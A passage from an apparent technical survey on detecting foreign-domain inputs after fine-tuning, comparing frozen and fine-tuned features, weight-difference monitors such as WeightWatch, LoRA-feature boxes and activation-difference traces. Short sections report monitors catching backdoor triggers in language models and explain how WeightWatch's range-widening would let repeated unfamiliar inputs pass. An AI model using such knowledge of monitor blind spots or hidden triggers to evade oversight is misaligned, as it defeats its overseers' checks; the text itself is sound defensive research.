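Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to connect error rates with information. If two domains are equally common and some score computed from $z$ mistakes the domain $d$ with error rate $e$, then

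$$I(d;z) \ge 1 - H_b(e), \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

At the threshold for FPR@95, the Mahalanobis monitor wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images and wrongly accepts 16.2% of foreign ones. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is 10.6%, so the features carry at least 0.51 of the 1 bit needed to tell familiar from foreign. The same calculation gives at least 0.24 bits for softmax confidence and 0.81 bits for the frozen DINOv2 features. These are lower limits, so a low value does not prove that the information is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly. Their results fit a partial loss of domain information better than the complete loss in the theorem.

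The results for colon tissue also vary more than the paper's summary suggests. The abstract gives an FPR@95 of 53% for detecting handwritten digits with a network trained on medical images. In the detailed results, 53.0% is the average over all eight foreign collections, and the figure for digits is 38.2%. Yang and colleagues report that ReAct, a variant of the energy score that caps large feature values, accepts 41.0% of chest X-rays as colon tissue, which they present as evidence that monitors fail even on nearby domains. But plain softmax confidence accepts only 3.3% of the X-rays and 96.1% of texture pictures. With fine-tuned DINOv2 features, the Mahalanobis distance accepts 0.3% of foreign images on average.

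Tiny ImageNet, one of the foreign collections, consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures, so it is close to the ResNet-50's original domain. The transferred domain is colon tissue. Energy accepted 89.3% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures as colon tissue and softmax confidence accepted 72.4%, but nearest neighbours accepted 5.0% and the Mahalanobis distance 3.1%, so the retrained features still separated the two domains well. This is an easy case, partly because everyday photographs look nothing like stained tissue, whereas chest X-rays from two hospitals are much more alike. Yang and colleagues also used other Tiny ImageNet pictures to choose the monitors' settings.

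The ResNet-50 also went through its retraining data 300 times and DINOv2 75 times, compared with 15 times in the study of peach leaves. Shorter retraining might erase less of the information that the monitor needs.

### Filtering with a frozen network first

Frozen features are good at recognising foreign domains, and fine-tuned ones are better at recognising new classes. The two-stage domain filter uses each for the task it suits:

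- Run the image through frozen DINOv2 and measure its distance to the training images by nearest neighbours, with $k = 50$. Reject it if the distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images.
- Run the remaining images through the fine-tuned network and apply an ordinary monitor to its features.

When both stages used nearest neighbours and the fine-tuned network was the ResNet-50, the FPR@95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% on foreign domains but stayed at about 64% on new classes. In a test with nearest neighbours, the filter improved detection of foreign domains on every collection and with every random choice of classes.

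The filter reduced the FPR@95 on foreign domains only from 16.2% to 11.8% when the second stage used the Mahalanobis distance. For colon tissue, it removed a little under half of the wrongly accepted images from each foreign collection, whereas nearest neighbours left almost none. This is puzzling because an image that the first stage rejects should stay rejected whatever the second stage does. The benchmark code may have combined the two scores in some other way, but Yang and colleagues do not discuss this.

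The filter requires running a second network on every image, and it rejects about 1% of familiar images by design. It also depends on clean training data. The rock photographs include a marble countertop in what looks like a kitchen, and outliers like this one push the distance threshold up to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. At that higher threshold, the filter accepted 52.5% of foreign images. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered this to 27.9%.

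A general-purpose network is a better candidate for the frozen network in Hospital B's filter than A's old network, even if it cannot diagnose pneumonia. B already has a copy of A's network, but A trained it on chest X-rays alone, so it may have lost domain information in the same way. The frozen networks in these experiments were trained on broad collections and never specialised.

### The same trade-off in language models

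Studies of language models had found this pattern two years earlier. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared a frozen RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned for ten passes. When the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the foreign texts came from other collections, distance scores on the frozen features had an FPR@95 of 0% in most cases and at most 1.9%. The best fine-tuned version had an FPR@95 of 24.8% on one of those collections. The result reversed when the foreign texts were new topics within the same collection of news stories. In that test, nearest-neighbour scores had an FPR@95 of 84.5% on the frozen features and 46.5% on the fine-tuned ones.

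Uppaal and colleagues explain this by the shape of the clusters in feature space. Before fine-tuning, the average feature vectors of different newsgroup topics were 1.5 degrees apart, so all the posts formed one tight cluster and foreign texts lay outside it. After a single pass of fine-tuning, the topics were about 91 degrees apart, and foreign texts fell in the space between the topic clusters. The extra separation does help detect new topics from a familiar source, because these start inside the single cluster.

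*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test closer to the example of the two hospitals, because the familiar and foreign texts have the same labels. The SST-2 and IMDB collections contain film reviews labelled positive or negative. The other two contain toxic and harmless messages, one from Twitter and the other from Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw). The table gives the FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis distance, in percent.

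| Familiar texts | Foreign texts | Frozen RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4 | 88.5 |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7 | 96.3 |
| Four collections (average) | New classes from the same collection | 70.7 | 33.9 |

The near-perfect results on film reviews may be largely due to a difference in length. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and SST-2 reviews average 19, so a monitor could tell them apart by length alone. Between Twitter and Wikipedia comments, even a monitor that uses frozen features wrongly accepts many texts from the other domain, so freezing a network doesn't guarantee a usable monitor.

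Chen and colleagues tested what fine-tuning had erased by training small classifiers on RoBERTa's features at successive points in its training on SST-2. The classifiers predicted a sentence's length and whether its word order had been disturbed, neither of which matters for sentiment. As fine-tuning went on, the model became more accurate on sentiment, but the classifiers became less accurate and the monitor got worse at detecting IMDB reviews. The classifiers' decline is more direct evidence of lost information than poor detection by a distance score, which can also fail when variation in many other features hides a small shift.

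If the loss of these features causes the problem, protecting them should reduce it. Kumar and colleagues' two-stage training lowered the average FPR@95 on foreign domains from 81.0% to 60.3%. That is still about twice the 29.9% for frozen features, and the rate on new classes rose from 33.9% to 41.6%. Two other methods of preserving the old features lowered the rate on foreign domains by less than five percentage points.

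GNOME, the method Chen and colleagues propose, also runs both the frozen and the fine-tuned network. It computes the Mahalanobis distance in each network's feature space, standardizes each distance using its mean and standard deviation on familiar validation texts, and averages the two. Its FPR@95 was 36.9% on foreign domains and 36.1% on new classes, close to that of the better single network in each case. An ensemble of five fine-tuned networks still had an FPR@95 of 80.6% on foreign domains, presumably because all five had lost similar information.

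Yang and colleagues prefer a filter to an average because averaging lets a weak score dilute a strong one. Suppose an image is six standard deviations farther than average in the frozen space but one standard deviation closer than average in the fine-tuned space. GNOME's average is 2.5, which may not stand out, whereas the filter rejects the image on the frozen-space score alone. But a filter cannot combine two moderately suspicious scores, and a hospital with similar-looking domains may see many images with such scores.

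### How much training, and on what objective

Fine-tuning on many domains can also remove this information. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, whose thousand classes span many domains. Detection got worse on three of four foreign collections. Yang and colleagues' argument assumes a single training domain, so it does not cover this case. Chen and colleagues observed that fine-tuning distorts features, which could affect networks fine-tuned on either one domain or many.

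The amount of training also matters. In one of Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC on foreign texts fell from 95.5% after one pass of fine-tuning to 91.9% after ten. They recommend stopping early if the monitor has to use the fine-tuned features. Training only the output layer avoids this loss, but in their tests it reached only 61% accuracy after 100 passes, while training the whole network reached 86% after ten.

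The training objective may also matter. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) compared two ways of fine-tuning large language models for classification. In generative fine-tuning, the model learns to write the label as text, and in discriminative fine-tuning it gets a new output layer that picks a class. Distance scores stayed more useful after generative fine-tuning. Generative fine-tuning also often improved detection compared with the model before fine-tuning, so further training does not always cause the damage seen in RoBERTa.

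There is less evidence for LoRA adapters. In *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026), Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, was trained with LoRA on SST-2. Its output entropy then detected newsgroup posts with an AUROC of 84.1%, but IMDB reviews with only 62.3%. Using five LoRA-trained models together raised the IMDB figure to 73.8%. These results don't show how much domain information the adapter erased, because they include no comparison with the frozen model's features and the score uses only the outputs. Some domain information clearly survives inside such models. In *LoRA-BAM* (2025), a box monitor on the LoRA layers of a model tuned on medical exam questions rejected more than half of the questions from every other subject tested, but only 3% of the medical ones.

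### Small differences between domains

Most of these tests compare very different domains. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) covers a subtler case, in which both groups were tweets. The tweets in one group originally contained emoticons, which the collectors removed, and those in the other mentioned chosen subjects. Vargas and colleagues plotted the frozen features of six language models along the two directions in which each model's features varied most, and the groups separated visibly in five of the models. But the method relies on looking at plots, and they call it qualitative.

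Frozen features also differ between medical images from different laboratories. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 15 frozen image networks on blood cells. Classifiers trained on their features had near-perfect F1 scores on the laboratory data they had learned from, and scores 34% to 72% lower on other collections. The largest measurable change in the features was a shift in their means. A domain classifier could use this kind of shift, but the study measured only the loss of accuracy and did not test how well a monitor would detect the change.

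### When one network learns both domains

The argument for collapse changes if hospital B trains on A's and B's images together, because the domain may then help predict the label. The following cases apply the theorem's logic and are not experimental results.

Suppose hospital A labels its images "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and hospital B labels its images "fracture" or "no fracture". Each label belongs to only one hospital, so features that determine the label also determine the domain. Even a fully compressed representation must keep that information, and the network's predicted label identifies the hospital.

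If both hospitals assign the same labels, equally often and by the same rule, knowing which hospital an input came from doesn't help the network predict the label once it has recognised the disease. Full compression would then remove the domain information, so training on data from both hospitals is not enough to preserve it for the monitor.

Other cases lie in between. With the earlier pneumonia rates of 10% and 30%, and equally many images from each hospital, the diagnosis carries only about 0.05 bits of information about the hospital, so a monitor would work poorly on a network that records only the diagnosis. But if B's radiologists count faint shadows as pneumonia and A's do not, the network needs information about the hospital to label faint shadows correctly, and it will keep that information if anything in the image reveals it.

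Training on A first and B afterwards does not give the same protection, because retraining uses only B's images and does not penalize the network for losing the difference between A and B. If B can obtain some of A's images, mixing them in and adding the hospital as a second label would train the features to keep the difference, though it might make the diagnosis less accurate.

### Training that removes the domain on purpose

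Some methods try to erase the domain from the features, so that a classifier trained on A's labels also works at B. Bradberry and Hase (2021), in *Introduction to Domain Adversarial Neural Networks*, describe a common design. A feature extractor feeds both a label predictor and a domain classifier. The domain classifier learns to tell A's features from B's, while the feature extractor learns to help the label predictor and to make the domain classifier fail. With $\mu$ as the weight given to the second goal, the extractor minimises

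$$L_{\text{label}} - \mu\,L_{\text{domain}}$$

The label loss uses only A's images, which have diagnoses, and the domain loss uses images from both hospitals. A layer reverses the sign of the domain gradient before it reaches the extractor, so both parts can learn in the same training step.

This can greatly improve accuracy. In an artificial example with two shifted clouds of points, Bradberry and Hase raised accuracy on the new domain from 55% to 95%. In a student project on finding similar questions, the AUROC of a model trained on an Ubuntu forum rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on an Android forum, without any labels from the Android forum. In terms of the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, such training is meant to shrink the divergence between the domains while keeping error on the original domain low.

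But a monitor relies on the divergence that this training removes. If the extractor succeeds completely, its features have the same distribution at both hospitals, and every score computed from them has an AUROC of 50%. This includes confidence and energy, because the network's outputs depend on the same features. In practice, the extractor may only fool the domain classifier it trained against, and a different classifier could still distinguish the hospitals.

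A monitor can still be needed after fine-tuning erases the domain from the features. Suppose the features are perfectly invariant, but pneumonia appears in 10% of hospital A's images and 30% of hospital B's. The network must then predict pneumonia equally often at both hospitals. If it predicts pneumonia for 10% of images, it misses at least 20 cases per 100 images at B. If it does so for 30%, it raises at least 20 false alarms per 100 images at A. At any rate in between, it makes both kinds of error, and the minimum numbers per 100 images at each hospital add up to 20. Correcting for the different frequencies requires knowing which hospital an image came from, and the features no longer contain that information.

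A separate frozen network avoids the conflict, because the monitor can use that network's features while the diagnostic network is trained to ignore the domain. The monitor can also use the image's source, if the hospital records it.

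## Can a monitor read the changes that fine-tuning made to the network?

A team that fine-tunes a network usually keeps the original version, so it can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the exact change. That change reflects the transferred domain, because every fine-tuning step used data from it. A monitor can measure how strongly the change affects the network's response to an input. It can also use the old network for comparison, which helps if the fine-tuned features have lost information about the domain.

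*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts such methods by whether they compare the two networks' weights, activations (the values inside their layers) or output probabilities. The methods come from research on language models, so applying them to the hospitals' X-rays is an extrapolation. In that research, the original domain is the broad mixture of text the base model learned from, and the transferred domain is something narrower, such as medicine.

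### Comparing the two networks' outputs

A language model gives a text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Fine-tuning on medical text raises the probability of medical text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use this directly as a score:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

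A low score means that the text fits the transferred domain. The score uses the likelihood ratio from the graininess example, with the old model representing "everything else". Small differences between the models compound with each word. If the new model assigns each word 1.1 times the probability that the old model does, it assigns a 100-word text about 13,800 times the probability.

They fine-tuned models on newsgroup posts and tested them on film reviews and other foreign texts. On the three foreign collections, the AUROC rounded to 100% with Llama 2 and was between 99.5% and 99.9% with Mistral. The old Llama model's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.8% on short sentences from film reviews, so it nearly always ranked the foreign text as more familiar. This is probably because newsgroup posts are longer, and every extra word lowers a text's probability. Dividing one model's probability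 by the other's removes most of this effect. The test was easy, though, since Uppaal and colleagues had already reached almost the same results with distances in a frozen RoBERTa.

Short questions contain too few words for the ratio to work well, so Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer first and computed the ratio on the question and answer together. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model tuned on mathematics problems calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60% and answered 30. The mismatch is much easier to detect from such an answer than from the question.

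The ratio requires running both models on every input. Like the ratio in the graininess example, it also needs a separate test of fit to catch outside inputs.

### WeightWatch: looking for the directions that changed

A monitor can also work from the weights. Take one matrix of the network, $W$, and let $\Delta W$ be its new values minus its old ones. If the matrix receives an input $a$, fine-tuning has changed its output by $\Delta W a$. The singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

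$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each part measures how much of the pattern $v_i$ the input contains and shifts the output in the direction $u_i$ by that amount multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_i$. A part has no effect on an input that contains none of its pattern.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that the strongest of these directions correspond to what the network learned in fine-tuning. The supporting case is training that repeats a single fixed input $v$ to a matrix. Each step changes the matrix by an error signal $g_t$ times that input, or $g_t v^{\top}$, so the total change has just one part, with input pattern $v$. With thousands of varied examples the change has many parts, and the argument only makes it plausible that the largest ones reflect what the examples had in common.

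Their monitor, WeightWatch, uses two matrices per layer. A layer of a language model contains an attention block, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. Each block ends in a matrix that writes its result into the running activations. The monitor works as follows:

- Subtract the old weights from the new ones in both matrices of each layer.
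- Decompose each difference and keep the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values.
- Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation after the layer and each of that layer's directions. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction.
- In use, flag an input if any token falls outside any of these ranges by more than 0.01.

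Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a typical input to the old network gives the activation (4, −3), which has a similarity of 0 to $u$. If another input contains the matching pattern and the change adds (3, 4), the activation becomes (7, 1) and the similarity rises to 0.71. If the normal range is −0.2 to 0.3, the monitor flags that input.

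The closest test to domain recognition uses models that have undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose its knowledge of a topic. That topic stands in for the transferred domain, because the extra training was about it. Zhong and Raghunathan recorded the normal ranges on about 30,000 chats that excluded the topic, holding some back to measure false alarms. They then asked the models questions about the topic. All figures are percentages.

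| Model and unlearned topic | Flagged from the question alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats | False alarms on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP (Harry Potter) | 86.00 | 91.00 | 1.79 | 0.72 |
| Zephyr-RMU (hazardous biology and cybersecurity) | 34.17 | 36.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Circuit Breaker (harmful requests) | 89.17 | 95.42 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The Harry Potter model is the most relevant to the two hospitals, because its makers used ordinary fine-tuning on altered facts. The other two methods redirect the model's activations on the topic, and both models sometimes produce nonsense when someone raises it. Light retraining on X-rays is less drastic. The monitor still missed almost two thirds of the questions put to Zephyr-RMU, so even a drastic change does not guarantee detection. The Harry Potter questions were also easy to recognise, because the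 instructions for generating them required each one to be identifiable out of context.

The same monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of attempts to use backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase in the prompt switches on.

These directions may not be specific to one fine-tune. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured how strongly individual tokens engage the weight change and found a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated fine-tunes of the same base model. Much of the response therefore comes from the base model's geometry. The paper corrected for this by standardising each token's score against at least five other fine-tunes plus a reference model, but a hospital is unlikely to have six retrained copies of its network.

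In WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan ran all three unlearned models on a mixture of user chats and collected the chats at the extreme ends of the recorded ranges. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these chats mentioned "Harry Potter", compared with 2 for Zephyr-RMU and 4 for Circuit Breaker. So at least some directions respond to the subject of the fine-tuning, even if others would appear after any fine-tuning.

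Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones also matters. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights without this step, detection ranged from perfect to no better than chance, depending on the model. They suspect that the weights' random starting values add noise when nothing is subtracted.

### How many samples a reliable range needs

For one direction, suppose the monitor has recorded $n-1$ ordinary inputs and receives one more from the same distribution. Any of the $n$ values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability $1/n$. It falls below all the others with the same probability. The chance of a false alarm on that direction is therefore $2/n$, and with $t$ directions the chance of at least one false alarm is at most

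$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, $2 \times 1{,}280 / n$ must be at most 0.01, so $n$ must be at least 256,000, and few hospitals have that many X-rays.

With 30,000 samples, the bound allows a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, but the measured rate was at most 1.79%. One reason is that the bound adds up the directions' alarm rates as if no two directions ever raised an alarm on the same input, whereas an odd input probably falls outside several ranges at once. The tolerance of 0.01 also lowers the measured rate. The real system differs slightly from this count because it skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's words and the model's. The bound covers only false alarms. More samples can only widen the ranges, which makes it easier for a transferred-domain input to fall inside them,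 as with the box monitors.

In the published procedure, WeightWatch widens the normal range after each flag to include the flagged input. This makes sense for catching the first use of a backdoor, but it would probably defeat a domain monitor. Suppose the range ends at 0.3 and images from hospital B have similarities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.52, in that order. The monitor flags the first image and extends the range to 0.50, so it accepts the second. It then flags the third, extends the range to 0.55 and accepts the fourth.

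Over a longer stream, the monitor flags an image only when it sets a new record. If B's images all lie above the normal range and arrive in random order, the $k$-th one sets a record with probability $1/k$. Among 1,000 images, the expected number of records is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5$$

So on that direction the monitor would flag seven or eight of B's thousand images and accept the rest. Other directions would add some flags, but those would also become rarer as the stream continued. This is an inference from the procedure, since Zhong and Raghunathan did not test a steady stream of this kind. It suggests recording the ranges on original-domain data and then keeping them constant, which requires having such data.

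Even with fixed ranges, a flag means only that the input differs from the original domain along a direction that fine-tuning changed. A knee X-ray might be flagged for this reason, or it might not differ along any of the changed directions, in which case the monitor would classify it as one of A's images.

### Using the adapter's own features

A LoRA adapter makes the change easier to observe, because everything it adds to a layer's output, $BAx$, is computed from the short vector $Ax$. At rank 8, $Ax$ has eight numbers, which contain only the information about the input that the adapter uses. A monitor can use $Ax$ as a feature vector.

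In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Llama 2. They attached rank-16 adapters at two places in each of 32 layers and trained them on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Joining all the $Ax$ vectors gave 2 × 32 × 16 = 1,024 numbers.

(The paper gives the total as 2,048.) They averaged these vectors over each question's tokens and compared them with the network's last-layer activations, using the Mahalanobis distance to the medical training questions. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling questions on other subjects from new medical exam questions.

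| Foreign questions | Last-layer activations | LoRA features |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 42.8 | 81.4 |
| Anatomy | 31.2 | 73.3 |
| College biology | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Computer science | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Professional law | 99.9 | 99.4 |

Both kinds of feature separate medicine from law. On anatomy, the last-layer score is well below 50%, which means that anatomy questions were usually closer to the training questions than new medical exam questions were. The LoRA features do much better on anatomy, but they come from all 32 layers, while the last-layer features come from only one. It is therefore unclear from the table how much of the gain is due to the adapter and how much to the earlier layers.

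Switching to the relative Mahalanobis distance also closed part of the gap. This score subtracts an input's distance to a broad background collection, here a set of biomedical research questions. With this correction, the last-layer features reached 73.0% on anatomy, almost the same as the LoRA features without it. The LoRA features therefore help most when a team has no suitable background collection.

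Salimbeni and colleagues recommend keeping the adapter separate from the main weights when the model is in use, because a merged layer never computes $Ax$. But the monitor needs only a copy of the small matrix $A$ and the layer's input $x$, so a team could merge the adapter for speed and still calculate $Ax$ separately. They also found that LoRA features shift much more than last-layer features as training continues, so retraining the adapter will probably mean rebuilding the monitor.

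### LoRA-BAM: boxes around the adapter's features

*LoRA-BAM* (June 2025) replaces the single distance with boxes. It draws boxes around clusters of the $Ax$ vectors from the fine-tuning questions, as Henzinger and colleagues did with ordinary features, and rejects any question whose vector falls outside every box.

Tight boxes would reject many legitimate questions that someone has merely worded differently. The method therefore enlarges each side in proportion to how much that feature varies within the cluster. If feature $j$ runs from $\ell_j$ to $u_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the new limits are

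$$\ell_j - \Delta\,\sigma_j \quad\text{and}\quad u_j + \Delta\,\sigma_j$$

With $\Delta = 1$, a feature that ranges from 0.20 to 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15 gets limits of 0.05 and 0.95. One that ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gets limits of 0.43 and 0.57, so a feature that hardly varies within the domain keeps narrow limits. The experimenters chose $\Delta$ so that the monitor accepted 95% of a calibration set of medical questions.

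They also changed the fine-tuning. Another language model reworded each training question, and an extra loss term penalised the distance between the adapter's features for the two versions. This trains the adapter to produce similar features for questions that mean the same thing.

The tests used a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, and 100 questions from each foreign subject. The table gives the percentage of questions each method rejected after training with the extra loss. Lower is better in the medical row.

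| Questions | LoRA-BAM | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, reworded | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Anatomy | 55 | 25 | 17 |
| Biology | 58 | 49 | 41 |
| Nutrition | 91 | 35 | 26 |
| Law | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Computer science | 84 | 77 | 81 |

The boxes help most on subjects close to medicine, where an ellipse around all the medical questions probably includes a lot of space with no medical questions in it. With 100 questions per subject, the gaps on anatomy and nutrition are too large to be due to chance, but those on law and computer science could be.

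The advantage depends on the extra loss. After ordinary fine-tuning, boxes with $\Delta = 1$ rejected 9% of the reworded medical questions and 54% of the computer science ones, while the Mahalanobis distance rejected 6% and 97% of the same questions. Comparing the two kinds of training is fairer when the boxes are set to reject similar shares of medical questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, boxes that rejected 45% of medical questions rejected 70% of anatomy questions. After training with the extra loss, boxes that rejected 48% of medical questions rejected 93% of anatomy questions, so the rewording step improves the features.

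Hospital B could not add this extra loss to a network it had already retrained. The loss changes the network as well as the monitor, and *LoRA-BAM* reports no figures for its effect on the accuracy of the model's answers. The experiments cover only one model, one transferred domain and few random seeds. For X-rays, the equivalent of rewording might be a small change in brightness or position, but a team would have to avoid changes that resemble the difference between the two hospitals' scanners. Otherwise, the loss would make the adapter insensitive to the differences that the monitor uses to tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart.

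### The part of the change that is the same for every input

A network fine-tuned on a narrow subject can show traces of that subject even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of language models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones for each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over all the texts. They then used standard tools to translate the average into words. The words included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice.

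The experiment covered 33 models with this kind of narrow training. A second language model received the translated words and some text generated using the differences, put five questions to each model, and had to identify the subject of that model's training. It got the broad aim right for 91% of the models. Without the translated words and generated text, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

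Their explanation is that all the training texts shared a theme, so a model could lower its error by leaning towards that theme all the time, whatever the input. To check this, they took the average difference $\bar\delta$ and restored the old activations along that one direction:

$$h' = P\,h_{\text{old}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{new}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

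Here $P$ projects a vector onto $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ gives the rest of the vector. Swapping in the old activations along $\bar\delta$ made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant shift was a form of overfitting. The result for the third was unclear, because swapping in old activations along any direction disturbed that model.

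This finding helps someone who wants to know what a network's fine-tuning was about, but it is a hazard for a domain monitor. The constant part is present for inputs from both domains, so it carries no information about where an input came from, and it can hide the part that does. Suppose the difference between the new and old activations averages (5, 0) on A's images and (5, 1) on B's. The two vectors have almost the same length, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.98. After the monitor subtracts A's average, (0, 0) and (0, 1) remain, and the hospitals are easy to tell apart. For an input $x$, the quantity to score is therefore

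$$d(x) = h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) - \bar\delta_A$$

where $\bar\delta_A$ is the average difference on original-domain data. Minder and colleagues did not build such a monitor, so how well $d(x)$ separates real domains is unknown. There is indirect support for removing what all inputs share. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the plain length of the activation difference as a score, and it failed on several models because it lumped together everything that fine-tuning had changed.

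Some monitors already make this correction. The Mahalanobis distance subtracts a mean, and WeightWatch records its ranges wherever the ordinary activations lie. The danger is greatest for a monitor that applies a threshold to the raw size of the difference without calibrating that threshold on original-domain inputs.

The constant part also depends on the training data. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 narrow training documents, as few as 4,000 extra texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of web text and narrow documents, the second language model no longer identified the broad aim on average. The fine-tuned models also tended to learn the intended facts less well. Broad training, such as teaching a model to hold conversations, left little or no trace. If hospital B mixes some of A's images into its retraining to reduce forgetting, the constant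 part should also shrink. That alone would not harm the monitor, but it is not known whether the useful, input-dependent part would shrink too.

The comparison may not need the exact version that fine-tuning started from. For five sets of false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier version, from before it was trained for conversation. The traces were weaker, but the second language model identified the fine-tuning about as well as it did with the exact starting version. This result again concerns the constant part, so it is only weak evidence that a domain monitor could use an earlier version.

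### Following concepts through a network that has not changed

Comparing the original and fine-tuned networks is worthwhile only if it works better than a monitor that uses the original network alone. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) provide a test in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, where they compare their monitor, which does not use a fine-tuned model, with the likelihood ratio, which does.

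The monitor uses one sparse autoencoder per layer to express that layer's activity as a list of concepts, most of them inactive. For each text, it averages each layer's list over the tokens, discards concepts that are active in too many kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest. This represents the text as a sequence of sets, one per layer.

The monitor then learns which concepts tend to follow which. Over the texts of the chosen domain, let $C(i,j)$ be the number of times that entry $i$ in one layer occurs together with entry $j$ in the next, and let $N(i)$ be the sum of these counts over all $j$. With $D$ entries per layer and a small constant $\alpha$, the estimated probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

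$$p(j\,|\,i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D}$$

A new text's score is the average of $-\log p(j\,|\,i)$ over the 100 pairs between each two neighbouring layers, averaged again over the layers. Suppose entry $i$ was active in 1,000 domain texts, so $N(i)$ is 10,000, and $j$ followed it in 900 of them. With $\alpha = 1$ and 16,000 entries, the probability is 901/26,000 and the pair's score is 3.4. If $j$ had never followed $i$, the probability would be 1/26,000 and the score 10.2, so a text with many unfamiliar transitions gets a high score.

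The transitions carry more information than the concepts alone. A simplified version that only checked whether a text's concepts had occurred in the domain had an average AUROC of 84.5%. Checking pairs from neighbouring layers raised it to 91.6%, and checking triples gave 91.3%.

The next table compares the AUROC, in percent, of the full method and the likelihood ratio on two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model from Google.

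| Familiar texts | Foreign texts | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 97.0 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.7 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| One news topic (AG News) | Three other topics (average) | 92 | 85 | 77 | 75 |
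| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Other requests | 73.9 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 84.9 |

When the foreign texts come from another collection, the ratio does better than the transitions every time. This case is the closest to the two hospitals, and it suggests that a fine-tuned version adds something useful. The transitions do clearly better only on AG News, where all the texts come from one collection and differ in topic, so the test is more about new classes than a new domain.

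Many of the mistakes on AG News were defensible. When business was the familiar domain, the science and technology stories that the monitor most readily accepted were about the earnings and takeovers of technology companies. When science and technology was the familiar domain, it accepted business stories about new software and telephone networks. These stories were labelled as one domain but their content fit the other, much like images from the ageing scanner at hospital B. Because the entries have descriptions, a person can look up which transitions led to a verdict, which is harder with a probability ratio.

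The results on CLINC150 show a limit of the method. The dataset's familiar domain covers 150 kinds of request, from banking to repairs, and Shaheen and Mendelson think the autoencoders' concepts are too coarse to distinguish them. With a domain that broad, almost any transition looks normal. The larger model did better on CLINC150 but worse on AG News, so using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem.

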